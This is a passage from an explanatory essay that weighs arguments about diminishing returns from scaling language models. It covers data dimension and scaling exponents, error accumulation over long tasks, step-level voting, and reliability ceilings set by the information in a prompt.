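Succi and colleagues infer that any data with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1 and is therefore "doomed to unsustainability". They expect rough data to have an even smaller exponent. In the classic theory of turbulence, a fluid's velocity varies too abruptly to have a well-defined slope, and similar roughness in training data would divide the exponent by three.

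Sharma and Kaplan derived 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, but this inference treats it as an upper bound. The true exponent equals 4/d only if the data has no special structure to exploit. If a problem splits into independent parts, for example, a network can learn each part separately, and the exponent depends only on the part with the most dimensions. In GPT-type models, Sharma and Kaplan measured an intrinsic dimension of at least 90. A dimension of 90 gives a lower bound of 0.044, and Kaplan and colleagues had observed an exponent of 0.076. So the exponent can exceed 4/d even when the data has many dimensions. In the theory, the loss also falls towards the entropy of the data, so 4/d applies to the exponent of the reducible loss, and the reply had just called that exponent irrelevant to large models.

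Some experiments support a link between dimension and exponent. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) reports that intrinsic dimension predicted how fast loss fell with more text in 125-million-parameter models trained on web pages, database code or simple stories. But an exponent measured in poorly trained models gives a misleading dimension. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a related formula, d = 2/exponent, and obtains a dimension of about 5.7 for language from the Chinchilla results. The same formula gives 26 with the 2020 exponent, and the paper attributes this higher figure to models trained on too little text.

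Liu and Gore doubt that the exponents depend on such details of the data. In their account, a network stores more features than it can keep separate, and doubling the network's width halves the interference between them. Its layers also make partly independent errors that average out as it gets deeper. Together, these effects give an exponent of one third for parameters. Different data would raise or lower the curve without changing its slope. Their formula fits the losses of three model families well, but they present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

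### From errors per step to the length of a task

Coveney and Succi concede that loss is a "slippery" measure of quality. A slightly wrong guess about the next word often does no harm, especially in reasoning the model can later revise. They expect this gap between loss and error to disappear once models have to do quantitative work. As evidence of poor returns, they say GPT-4.5 brought no substantial improvement in mathematics and science. OpenAI's launch figures contradict this, with large gains over GPT-4o on AIME and GPQA.

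Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, makes a similar complaint about benchmark scores. He drew an S-curve through the MMLU-Pro scores of two models and estimated that going from 90 to 95 percent takes 5.6 times the compute, "for just five additional percentage points". Two models from different companies are a weak basis for a curve. But even if the estimate is right, those five points halve the error rate, from 10 to 5 percent, and 5.6 times is a small fraction of the increase in resources that Succi and colleagues calculate for halving the loss.

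Whether halving an error rate is worth much depends on the length of the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula for a chain of steps around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete without a mistake half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
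|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to a single-step score but makes the longest task a model can manage ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues apply this to METR's finding that the length of software task that leading models complete half the time was doubling every seven months. If that length starts at one step and keeps doubling, accuracy per step has to rise from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and then 96 percent. The gains shrink from 21 points to 4, so someone who looked only at a short test would think progress was slowing.

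The formula does not show that pretraining alone can produce such growth. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling the task length would take 49 to 91 times the compute, or about three years at fourfold annual growth. METR's doubling time was much shorter. Better training methods and longer thinking probably explain much of the difference. Error rates can also fall faster than loss. In Laber and colleagues' addition task, using 2.7 times as many parameters halved the error rate and doubled the length.

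### An experiment with running totals

Sinha and colleagues also measured how long models could keep going on a simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure came from errors in carrying out the steps.

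The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, though first-turn accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished them. The gains from size did not seem to diminish, but the researchers did not try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

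Accuracy also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula does not allow for. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When the record contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, though larger models showed almost no decline. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may respond to a record full of mistakes by making more.

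Qwen3 models with reasoning training did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers increased the number of words per turn until a model's success rate fell below 80 percent. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models, could not get past six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, handled more than 100.

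| Reasoning model | Most words summed in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake per 10,000 words. Sinha and colleagues warn that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks. Real tasks offer many possible actions, and their steps vary in difficulty. The numbers in a sum can also be added in any order, so a long turn is easier than a problem in which each step depends on the last.

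### Whether errors have to pile up

Coveney and Succi expect errors to accumulate because of how networks learn. A network learns by turning simple inputs into complicated outputs, and they suspect that this produces fat-tailed errors, where extreme errors are far more common than under a normal bell curve. Averages then converge very slowly, and in one of their examples, reaching ordinary accuracy takes 10,000 times as many samples. They add that very large datasets always contain many coincidental correlations, which a model may learn as if they were real. Training on text from other models could then pass errors on to the next generation until the information in it collapses.

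Their evidence for this chain of events is thin. They show that a network's outputs need not follow a bell curve, but they acknowledge that this does not make the tails fat and that the outcome depends heavily on the network's details. They also present the collapse as avoidable. The small models that scored above 80 percent on GSM8K and MATH had trained largely on solutions written by other models, so synthetic text does not always degrade a model. The rewritten records in Sinha and colleagues' experiment are better evidence that errors accumulate, since they show that one mistake can make the next more likely.

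Developers can keep errors from accumulating by catching them early. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, in more than a million steps without a mistake. A model working alone with a 1 percent error rate per step would typically fail within about 100 steps. The researchers split the puzzle into the smallest possible steps, had models vote on each one, and discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable.

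Voting on every step works well because the chance of a wrong majority falls very quickly with more votes. The figures below assume a 1 percent error rate and independent mistakes.

| Attempts at each step | Chance of a wrong majority | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2,300 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 70,000 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2 million |

Using seven times the inference compute reduces the error rate by a factor of about 29,000. With an exponent of 0.1, the same reduction would take more than 10^44 times the resources. The true gain is smaller because real mistakes are partly correlated, and many tasks do not divide into steps that a model can attempt separately. Voting once on the whole answer is much less effective. In preliminary tests by Sinha and colleagues, it lengthened the running totals only slightly. On this puzzle, a system built from several models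 escaped the limits of its parts, which Coveney and Succi considered very unlikely for such systems.

### Ceilings that scale cannot raise

A larger model cannot recover information that the prompt does not contain, so some limits on reliability do not depend on the model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes. Suppose eight answers are equally likely to be correct, which is three bits of uncertainty, and the prompt narrows them to two. The prompt has removed two of the three bits, so the ceiling is two thirds.

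Majumdar divides the missing part into a gap that more information could close and a permanent gap. If the last bit in the example depends on a fact in the user's files, giving the model those files raises the ceiling to 1, but the gap is permanent if that bit depends on the reader's taste.

| Kind of task | Ceiling from the prompt alone | Ceiling with all relevant information |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs, arithmetic, fully specified code | 1 | 1 |
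| Factual questions, medical diagnosis, vaguely specified code | below 1 | 1 |
| Creative writing, open-ended advice | below 1 | below 1 |

A comparison of published benchmarks fits this pattern. The leading models had close to perfect scores on the mathematics tests where they were nearly tied, but on most writing tests the best scores had levelled off well below the maximum. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe the ceilings and similar models might level off together for other reasons.

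The distinction also explains why a floor in the loss need not limit reasoning. Many programs can meet the same specification, so even a perfect model cannot predict which one a programmer wrote. Its loss stays above zero, though it can still write a correct program every time. Part of the irreducible loss comes from choices like these, which do not affect whether an answer is right.

A model may not reach a ceiling of 1 on long outputs. Majumdar shows that if every step has at least a fixed risk of an unacceptable error, the chance of success falls at least exponentially with length. This agrees with Coveney and Succi about uncorrected errors. Checks slow the decline, because an error then affects only the steps before the next check. They work best when mistakes show up close to where they occur, as in code, and poorly for a poem, whose quality depends on the whole. Mathematics written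 for a proof checker is the most favourable case. In a proof of 10 million lines, an author who got one line in 10,000 wrong would make about 1,000 mistakes, and the checker would reject the proof until every one was fixed.
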